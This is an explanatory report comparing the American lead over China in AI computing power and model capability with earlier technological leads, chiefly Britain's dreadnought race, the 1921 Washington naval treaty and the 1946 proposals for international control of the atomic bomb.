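# What leads in AI computing power, and earlier technological leads, have been used for

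## What a lead in computing power is and how it can be spent

A country or company holds a technological lead when it can build something its rivals cannot yet build, or can build far more of it than they can. Britain once held such a lead in battleships, and the United States in atomic bombs and supercomputers. In artificial intelligence (AI), a lead depends largely on compute, the computing power developers use to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it.

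A compute lead means having more of this computing power than a rival. Analysts state it as a ratio or as a share of the world total. A capability lead is the number of months a rival needs to match the leader's best model. The United States holds both over China, but its compute lead is large and its capability lead is short. An American company or government that wants to use its advantage has to know which of these leads it is using.

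### Who makes the chips and who owns them

American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the leading ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, with more than 60 percent of it from the American company Nvidia, which designs the H100. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

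H100-equivalents measure the computing power of different AI chips against that of Nvidia's widely used H100. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because it leaves out memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American export rules, with little arithmetic power but a great deal of memory bandwidth. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only some 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for answering users' requests. Compute can also be measured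 by the electricity that chips use. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project on European AI, puts China's share of world compute at about 5 percent in H100-equivalents but 11.5 percent in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

Ownership is even more concentrated than design. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all the compute they use.

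China cannot yet close the gap with chips from its own factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's compute, which is the basis for the 1 percent estimate.

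### Why the national shares differ

Published figures for China's share of AI compute range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because analysts counted different things.

The highest figure counts machines by location. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) and China 15 percent. The dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only the clusters that researchers could find. Tech Jacks Solutions, in its news brief *Epoch AI*, puts that coverage at 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds because outsiders can see so little of China's computing infrastructure. Counting by location also credits a data centre to its host country even when a foreign company owns it or is its only user.

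The lowest figure counts chips by who bought them. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. This count covered a later date and far more of the world's chips than the cluster data did. It deliberately excluded chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI has included smuggled Nvidia chips in its ownership data since 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), so figures from before and after that date do not measure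 the same thing.

Rented chips are even harder to count. ChinaTalk tried to add up China's computing power from every channel and arrived at 460,000 H100-equivalents imported legally, 904,000 made in China, 452,000 smuggled and about 1,026,000 rented. The total is roughly 2.8 million, or 14 percent of ChinaTalk's world estimate of 20 million. The rented share is the largest and least certain, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this scattered, distant capacity for large training runs. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If Carnegie is right, counting chips by owner misses the ones that matter most to China's best models.

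The newest figures, which Epoch AI reported in October 2026, use customs data to track where AI chips go. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This is probably the best pair of numbers for the national lead, but they count a server in Malaysia as Malaysian regardless of who rents it.

### From a ratio to a length of time

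A ratio does not tell a leader how long it has, but growth rates allow a rough conversion. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the rival, and the rival's stock grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the rival has *g*^*t* times what it started with, so it reaches the leader's present level when *g*^*t* = *R*, that is, when

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

A lead in computing power lasts longer when compute grows more slowly. Stanford HAI reports that world AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold lead equals about 1.9 years of growth (ln 10 / ln 3.3). Epoch AI found that the compute in newly sold chips has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the whole stock settles at that pace, a tenfold lead would equal 2.5 years of growth. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth, measured in gigawatts, will fall to 1.25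 times a year by 2031. A tenfold lead would then equal about ten years of growth.

The same formula turns the rival counts of the American lead into time:

| What the count covers | US lead over China | Years at 3.3× growth | Years at 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters by location, May 2025 (75% and 15%) | 5 times | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| All chips China can reach, with every other chip credited to the US | 6 times | 1.5 | 2.0 |
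| Chips by destination since 2022 (72% and 10%) | 7 times | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (five US companies against all Chinese ones) | about 14 times | 2.2 | 2.9 |

These figures are calculated as if China's stock grows as fast as the world's. Its share has been shrinking, so the true times are probably longer. Different assumptions about smuggling and renting change the estimates by months, but the compute lead stays well above a year.

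### Why the models are only months apart

The gap between models is much shorter. To measure it, analysts take the follower's best score and look up when the leader first reached that level. On Epoch AI's aggregate index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, even though Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips.

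The gap varies with the task. In cybersecurity, the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, is six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Some analysts see hardly any gap overall. Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford index as finding that it has "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and the two countries trading first place since early 2025. In Epoch AI's index, however, every model at the frontier since 2023 is American. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units, since a follower can still need months to make up a few percent in score. Time is the more useful unit for deciding how to use a lead, and three to seven months is a fair estimate for late 2026. That estimate covers only released models, and a company may have a better one that it has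 not released.

The leader is therefore about two years ahead in compute but only a few months ahead in capability. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the leading model many questions and trains on the answers, which lets it skip much of the leader's trial and error. Published research has a similar effect, because a laboratory can learn a method by reading a paper instead of repeating the many failed runs that led to it. However, Stanford HAI notes that leading American developers now withhold their training code and the size of their datasets.

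Algorithmic efficiency, meaning the same performance from less computing, probably matters most. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor *e* each year, and the follower learns those methods promptly, then the follower's useful compute grows by *g* × *e* a year, and the formula becomes *t* = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *e*). With a tenfold lead and growth of 3.3 times a year, the gap shrinks from 1.9 years to one year if *e* is 3, and to eight months if *e* is 10, which is close to the average that Epoch AI observed. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the right value of *e*. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, a related but different measure, fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B as an example of how much careful data selection can do. It has nearly 90 times fewer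 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. The newsletter Interconnects likewise credits the near-frontier results of the earlier Kimi K3 to steady work on data, algorithms and architecture, with "far, far fewer resources" than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Another, simpler reason is that a follower doesn't need as many chips as the leader, only enough for one good training run. Epoch AI points out that the median estimate of smuggled chips alone is comparable to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025. A larger stock lets the leader run more experiments at once and serve more users and AI agents, but a ranking of each country's best model doesn't measure those advantages.

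### Four ways to spend a lead

A leader can put its advantage to four uses.

Investing in safety means spending time, money or compute on precautions instead of on making a system more capable. A developer that is 93 days ahead and spends a month on extra testing gives up a third of its lead.

Standards are rules or technical norms that others adopt because the leader has already adopted them, or because the leader controls something they need.

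Negotiating from strength means offering to limit or give up an advantage in return for limits on the rival. It requires the leader to have something to trade and the rival to believe that the leader will give it up.

Racing means using a lead to extend or keep it, without slowing down for safety or to reach an agreement. A leader can race deliberately and for defensible reasons, such as distrust of whoever is second.

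One act can serve two of these uses at once. Suppose a country sells advanced chips only to states that adopt its security rules. The condition spreads a standard, and the refusal to sell to everyone else keeps the country ahead. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would also do both. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes it, member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict essential inputs to states that stay out. An excluded state could reasonably see the members' safety regime as a blockade. Leading countries usually profess several motives, so what they gave up is a better guide to how they used their lead. If a country neither slowed down nor surrendered anything, racing was at least one of the uses.

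### Five questions for every case

Battleships, bombs and data centres have little in common as objects, so a comparison between them needs fixed questions.

1. How large and lasting was the lead? The ratio and the time both matter, since a tenfold advantage in chips can go with a three-month advantage in models.
2. Who could decide how to spend it? A president can command an arsenal. In AI, one set of companies owns most of the chips, another set rents them to build models, and the government licenses exports, so no single party holds the whole lead.
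3. Who gained or lost by restraint? A chip maker loses sales when its government restricts exports, while a developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Those who would pay for restraint are often the ones with a say in it.
4. Could compliance be checked? Verification, the means by which one party confirms that another is keeping a promise, looks difficult for compute at present. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for China's total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and when it asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would answer. An agreed ceiling would mean little with numbers that loose.
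5. What did the rival do next? It may sign an agreement, copy the technology, find a way round the restriction or build its own. China has so far smuggled chips, rented them and manufactured them, all at the same time.

A handful of chosen cases can show that a given use of a lead was possible and trace how a leader came to it. They cannot show how often leaders behave that way, because the cases are few and became famous for being unusual. When several conditions occur together in four or five episodes, it is also hard to tell which of them caused the outcome. The technologies differ as well. Computing power can be rented abroad, for example, unlike atomic bombs in 1946. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists the standard objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies build it, it is hard to detect, experts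 disagree about its dangers, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, since learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This justifies using the comparison to find warnings and to widen the range of policies people will consider, but gives much less support for using it to make predictions. A pattern that holds from battleships to supercomputers could still fail for AI, the first of these technologies that a follower can partly copy by asking it questions.

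## Battleships, 1906–1936: from building race to treaty

In the early twentieth century, battleships were the usual measure of naval power. Britain had more of them than any other country in 1906, when it launched a new kind that made the rest of its fleet obsolete. It then had to outbuild Germany in the new kind as well. The United States could have outbuilt everyone in 1921, but offered to scrap every large warship it was building.

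### HMS Dreadnought and the German answer

HMS *Dreadnought* had a main battery of heavy guns of a single size, whereas earlier battleships carried a few heavy guns and many medium ones. Its turbines drove it at 21 knots, faster than existing battleships. Since 1889 Britain had tried to keep a navy at least equal to those of any two other countries combined, but much of that navy's strength lay in older ships that were slower and less heavily armed than *Dreadnought*.

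Admiral John Fisher, who ran the Royal Navy from 1904 to 1910, had to save money without giving up naval supremacy, because the economy was slowing and the government wanted to pay for old-age pensions. Ross argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher did not see battleships as the future. In May 1904 Fisher wrote that torpedoes and submarines had left the existing type of battleship without a use. He wanted submarines to guard home waters and fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers to protect the empire and its trade. The 1905–06 budget accordingly provided for only one battleship and four armoured cruisers, one of which the navy later dropped.

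Ross offers three possible reasons why Fisher rushed the battleship. First, sceptics who judged navies by their battleships would find turbines more convincing in a battleship than in a cruiser. Second, the public would probably insist on more battleships anyway, so it made sense to build good ones. Third, the navy owned the Portsmouth yard that built *Dreadnought*, so Fisher could have the ship built fast enough that rivals might hesitate.

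Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz's Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900 had already committed Germany to building a battle fleet, and Germany soon responded to the new design with a supplementary law in 1906. According to Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, the design wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany a chance to compete. By 1908 the two countries were in an expensive race to build dreadnoughts, the name for all ships of the new type, and Britain had to pay for its lead a second time. Britain stayed ahead throughout and had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers when war came in 1914, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

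Britain also made repeated offers to limit building, which Tirpitz rejected, as John Maurer notes in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Germany wanted a fleet more than most things Britain could offer in return.

### Did Britain start the race?

Historians disagree, partly because they interpret Fisher's aims differently. Arthur Marder, writing in the 1960s, held that the Admiralty had already identified Germany as the main threat and that other navies were planning similar ships. On that view, Britain joined a race that was coming anyway. Ross describes later historians' emphasis on other motives. Jon Sumida stressed the shortage of money. Charles Fairbanks pointed to the savings from using fewer types of gun, and to the French cruisers that threatened British merchant shipping. Nicholas Lambert saw a plan to defend the whole empire more cheaply,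 in which Germany was only one concern.

John Brooks argued in 2007 that *Dreadnought* needlessly provoked the rivalry. The Admiralty's long-standing policy had been to let other navies introduce radical designs, then overtake them using Britain's superior shipyards. Fisher gave up that advantage by going first with a ship that Germany had to respond to. Brooks thinks one more generation of conventional battleships would have delayed the race without endangering Britain. Ross replies that such ships would have been too slow and too lightly armed compared with the battlecruisers Britain had already ordered.

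Marder is right that the idea was not a British secret. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a battleship with a single calibre of heavy gun, and an American naval lieutenant proposed another that year. Germany's building laws were older than both plans. So *Dreadnought* did not cause German naval expansion, and somebody would probably have built a similar ship within a few years. But Brooks makes a good case about timing. Britain's lead was more expensive for Germany to overcome while the old battleships still counted, and Britain had the most to gain from waiting.

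### The American offer of 1921

The First World War ended Germany's naval challenge, but three of the victors then began competing with each other. In 1916 Congress had authorised 156 warships, including 16 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). By late 1921 the United States had finished one of the 16, and the other 15 were between 4 and 86 percent complete. Japan planned a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had ordered four ships larger than HMS *Hood*, its newest and biggest.

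The American lead therefore consisted of money, shipyards and unfinished hulls. In the same volume, Thomas Buckley disputes the common complaint that the United States gave away naval supremacy, arguing that its supremacy was only potential.

Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships each country should destroy. The text in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) gives these figures:

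| | New ships to give up | Tons | Older ships to scrap | Tons | Total tons | Ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 | 10 |

The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 new ships. The Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) put the total at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes Britain's four new ships, but the count of 66 does not. Hughes also proposed that nobody build a capital ship for ten years and that no replacement exceed 35,000 tons.

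The three fleets would end up in the ratio 5:5:3, with about 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. Hughes based this on existing strength rather than on what each country said it needed, because he expected arguments about need to be endless. The Australian Press Association reported that a half-built ship counted as half a ship. By that method, Japan's strength was nearer 50 than 60 percent of the American or British fleet, so the ratio gave Japan slightly more than its existing strength justified.

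### Why Washington traded its lead

Congress did not want to pay for the ships, because Americans wanted lower taxes after the war and legislators were more interested in reducing the national debt than in finishing the 1916 programme. Markle (1985) reports in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* that two senators in the American delegation, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, told a fellow delegate that Congress would never fund what the navy was asking for. Hughes was therefore bargaining with ships that the United States might soon have abandoned without getting anything in return.

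Building would not have secured much of a lead either. According to an estimate Buckley gives, if all three countries had completed their programmes, American, British and Japanese capital-ship tonnage would have stood at 10:11:9 by 1928. Hughes's ratio, on the same scale, was 10:10:6. The United States could therefore get a better position against both rivals by scrapping ships than by finishing them, provided the rivals would otherwise have finished theirs. Many Americans doubted that Britain and Japan could afford to do so.

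Maurer gives good evidence against some writers' further claim that the treaty was irrelevant because tight budgets would have stopped the race anyway. The British government had reluctantly decided in the winter of 1920–21 to compete if talks failed. The American, British and Japanese navies all expected any agreement to leave room for new battleships, so a managed build-up looked more likely than deep cuts. President Warren Harding told a friendly journalist that the United States would join the race if the others refused. Lodge did not expect Britain or Japan to accept the American offer, and thought a refusal would put the blame on them. Harding expected a refusal to persuade Congress to support a larger navy. The offer was a real attempt to negotiate from strength, backed by a willingness to race if it failed.

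The timing also helped. Maurer estimates that with another year's work, five more battleships and two battlecruisers would have been over half finished, and much harder to give up. Japan, for example, refused to part with the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had hurried to complete. It kept the ship, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

Britain and Japan had their own reasons to accept. Britain owed the United States a huge war debt, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that naval spending would stifle the economic recovery. In Japan, naval construction was taking as much as a third of the national budget. Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo had admitted in 1919 that Japan could not win a building contest with the United States.

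### The ratio, the bases and the decoded cables

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength rather than 60. According to Sadao Asada, another contributor to the Goldstein and Maurer volume, Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, which on paper was too weak to win. At 10:6 it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was enough.

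Hughes could read much of what Tokyo told its delegates. The Black Chamber, a codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, had broken the Japanese diplomatic ciphers. On 28 November it intercepted a cable that set out Japan's fallback positions. Tokyo instructed its delegates to seek a ratio of 10:7, then 10:6.5. After that they could accept 10:6 if Japan kept the *Mutsu* and the powers reduced or froze their Pacific defences. They were to avoid Hughes's original terms if possible.

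The final bargain was very close to the third position. By 12 December Japan had accepted 10:6, and the powers had agreed in outline not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but left out Hawaii, Singapore and Japan's home islands. It gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, a larger concession than the ratio suggests, since an American fleet would have no strong base near the fighting. Washington gave up little by agreeing to it, because Congress had no intention of paying for those bases.

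The codebreakers deserve only part of the credit, because Hughes had fixed the ratio before the conference began. On 27 November, the day before the famous intercept, he told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by it. The ambassador had already reported that Japan's cabinet wanted an agreement and would not back its delegation in an extreme position. Markle concludes that the intercepts mostly confirmed Hughes's plan. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), an official American account, calls them of "mixed importance" but says that they helped to push Japan to its minimum. Both judgements fit the dates. The cables made it safer for Hughes to hold to the ratio, and he learned from them what Japan would take in exchange.

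### Who decided, who paid and who could check

Both leads were large, but a new design could quickly end Britain's and a vote in Congress could quickly end America's. *Dreadnought* was the project of a navy chief with strong political connections, whereas in 1921 political leaders overruled their naval staffs. The US Navy's General Board wanted twice Japan's strength and the whole 1916 programme. Hughes ignored it, and the Senate approved the treaty with one vote against, without hearing from any naval officers. Lloyd George's government was ready to accept the halt in building despite its senior admiral's objections, and Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 percent although his own naval experts objected.

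Limits on battleship building helped taxpayers and hurt admirals and shipyards, but they saved less money than it might seem. American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s. The historian William Braisted suggests that money not spent on battleships went to naval aviation and to converting two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Idle shipyards also lost skilled workers, which was a problem when the country had to rearm.

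Capital ships suited an agreement because they were few, enormous and slow to build. Hughes could list them by name and use tonnage as a single measure of strength. But counting ships had failed before. In 1909, reports that Germany was secretly getting ahead of its published timetable caused a political crisis in Britain. Materials for ships due to be started in April 1909 were apparently being assembled in November 1908, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. The American proposal of 1921 addressed this problem by requiring governments to report when they laid each keel and forbidding them to make parts for a replacement ship before authorising it.

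However, the treaty had no inspection procedures. Buckley finds that most of the serious violations came in the 1930s, after relations had worsened. Tonnage is also a poor measure of a ship's quality. The United States learned the speed of Japan's modernised battleship *Nagato* only by breaking a naval code. Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft because navies could easily adapt commercial ones.

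### What the treaty did not stop

Hughes had wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. France, offended by its small share of battleships, would accept that share only if the number of these smaller ships was not limited. Britain also privately wanted more cruisers. The treaty signed on 6 February 1922 therefore did not limit the number of smaller ships, and Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes. Maurer considers this competition much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

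The United States tried to extend the ratio at Geneva in 1927. Britain said it needed 50 to 70 cruisers to protect its empire, the Americans refused, and the talks collapsed. This time the United States had no half-built fleet to trade, and it had not even built up to its existing limits. Hughes later blamed this shortfall for the failure of further conferences. Congress authorised 15 cruisers in 1929, partly out of anger over Geneva. The London treaty of 1930 extended the battleship holiday to 1936 and set cruiser limits for the three largest navies, but allowed Japan more than 60 percent.

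That did not satisfy the Japanese navy. The prime minister had to override the naval staff to sign the London treaty, and the politicians who favoured cooperation soon lost influence. The Depression and the fighting in China made Japanese politics more radical. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the naval treaties, and it did not sign the agreement that the other powers reached in London in 1936. It then began building the *Yamato* class, the giant battleships that the treaties had delayed for 15 years.

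Buckley blames American leaders for treating the 5:5:3 ratio as a guarantee of safety. In 1921 Hughes had tied the ratio to a wider settlement in Asia, including the end of Britain's alliance with Japan, but his successors negotiated only about ships. Maurer puts more weight on changes inside Japan, which no ratio could have prevented. In his view, Britain and the United States made the serious mistake of the 1930s by trying to save the limits instead of treating Japan's departure as the signal to rearm.

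## The American atomic monopoly and what followed, 1945–1962

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had, but only at the end of a long series of steps. Its 1921 offer to scrap warships seems a much smaller sacrifice, since Congress probably would not have paid to finish them, but Hughes had volunteered those ships on the first day of the conference. The atomic talks failed within the year. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the United States responded by developing a far more powerful one.

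### A monopoly of very few bombs

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but at first it had hardly any. The official totals in the table up to 1961 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the last comes from the department's *Stockpile Numbers* (2017).

| Year | Weapons | Year | Weapons | Year | Weapons |
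|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 1951 | 438 | 1957 | 5,543 |
| 1946 | 9 | 1952 | 841 | 1958 | 7,345 |
| 1947 | 13 | 1953 | 1,169 | 1959 | 12,298 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1954 | 1,703 | 1960 | 18,638 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1955 | 2,422 | 1961 | 22,229 |
| 1950 | 299 | 1956 | 3,692 | 1962 | 25,540 |

The United States built seven weapons in 1946, the year of the talks, and four in 1947. Production was slow largely because many of the wartime scientists had gone back to their universities and the reactors that made plutonium had technical problems; restraint played little part.

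Secrecy hid the number of American atomic bombs even from people who needed to know it, so the government was bargaining over its lead without knowing how large it was. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that a military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs were available when there were about seven. President Harry Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few the country had.

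American officials also misjudged how long the lead would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward for that. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably continue until 1956. Bush and Conant were much nearer the truth, but the longer estimates shaped policy, and officials who expected a decade of superiority had little reason to concede much for an agreement.

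### Stimson's direct approach

Secretary of War Henry Stimson at first hoped to use the bomb to change the Soviet Union from within. In July 1945 he advised Truman to consider whether it could be safe to share the discovery before Moscow put into effect the freedoms promised in its constitution. By September he had decided that demanding internal change as a condition of sharing would only cause resentment.

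His new proposal, dated 11 September, is in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use a bomb without the others' consent. The three governments might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

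Stimson thought the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb, but that the timing mattered less than whether it would be a willing partner by then. He expected that if the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to build their own. He admitted his approach might help Moscow get a bomb a little sooner. He insisted that the offer come directly from Washington, with British support, because he did not believe the Soviets would take a large international conference seriously.

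The memorandum did not mention inspection or penalties, and Zaidi and Dafoe think Stimson had worked out that part poorly. When the cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, some of those present thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed him, supported the plan in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But Truman took the matter to the United Nations, the kind of forum Stimson had warned against, and in December Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

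### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

To prepare for the commission, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member. The board's plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946), started from the view that inspection alone could not work. The same uranium and plants can be used for power or for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended.

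The consultants proposed to avoid this problem by changing who owned the plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power reactors under licence. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation, whatever it said the mine was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

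The report made the weak technical assumption that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel, making it unsuitable for bombs, by mixing in another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight). It acknowledged that a determined country might reverse the process, and other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical. The report also left open when the United States would stop making bombs and what would happen to those it had.

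### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan, and gave him the power to make policy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005), then presented a harsher version of the plan. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse.

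| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the authority, then transfer plants and information in stages | Survey raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union | Ban atomic weapons |
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Private industry can run them under inspection or licence | No international ownership |
| Violations | No fixed system of punishment | Swift and certain punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto stays |
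| American bombs | Given up late, with their fate left open | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Each permanent member of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto the council's decisions. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations, and the argument over it took up much of the talks. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the issue hardly mattered, because the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a veto could not prevent the other powers from fighting.

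The order of the steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The plan required it to disclose its research and uranium before the United States gave up any bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have collected the information and then withdrawn, losing little. Gromyko's proposed sequence was just as one-sided, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

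On 30 December the UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko objected that the plan violated the UN Charter and that banning the weapons should come first. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, unlike in the commission.

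### Why the plan failed

Some critics blame the American terms. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), a group of scientists at the Brookhaven laboratory criticised the American delegation for offering its proposals on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

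Others believe that Stalin would have rejected any terms. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, he did not seem to fear an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that is right, Stalin was determined to have a bomb partly because he expected the United States to keep its own, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

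Inspection was a problem even for governments that wanted an agreement. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret programme, inspectors would have had to search much of the country. Their findings would have given the US Air Force a list of targets, so Soviet leaders would have been accepting a military risk as well as an insult to their sovereignty. The ownership scheme in the Acheson–Lilienthal report would have reduced the need to guess at intentions, but inspectors would still have had to look for hidden plants.

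Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several obstacles would have prevented agreement. That seems right for the plan Baruch presented, but less certain for Stimson's, because the United States never offered it. By privately proposing a halt to production in 1946, the United States would have given up little, since it was making seven bombs a year. But the proposal would not have solved the inspection problem, and the evidence about Stalin suggests that he would have continued his programme in secret.

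Agreement was also difficult because of what each side would have had to give up. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, and its commanders saw the bomb as their main answer to Soviet ground forces in Europe. Giving it up would have meant either a larger army or a weaker defence. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stay without a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Neither government yet bore the full burden of an arms race, and most American officials were not looking more than ten years ahead.

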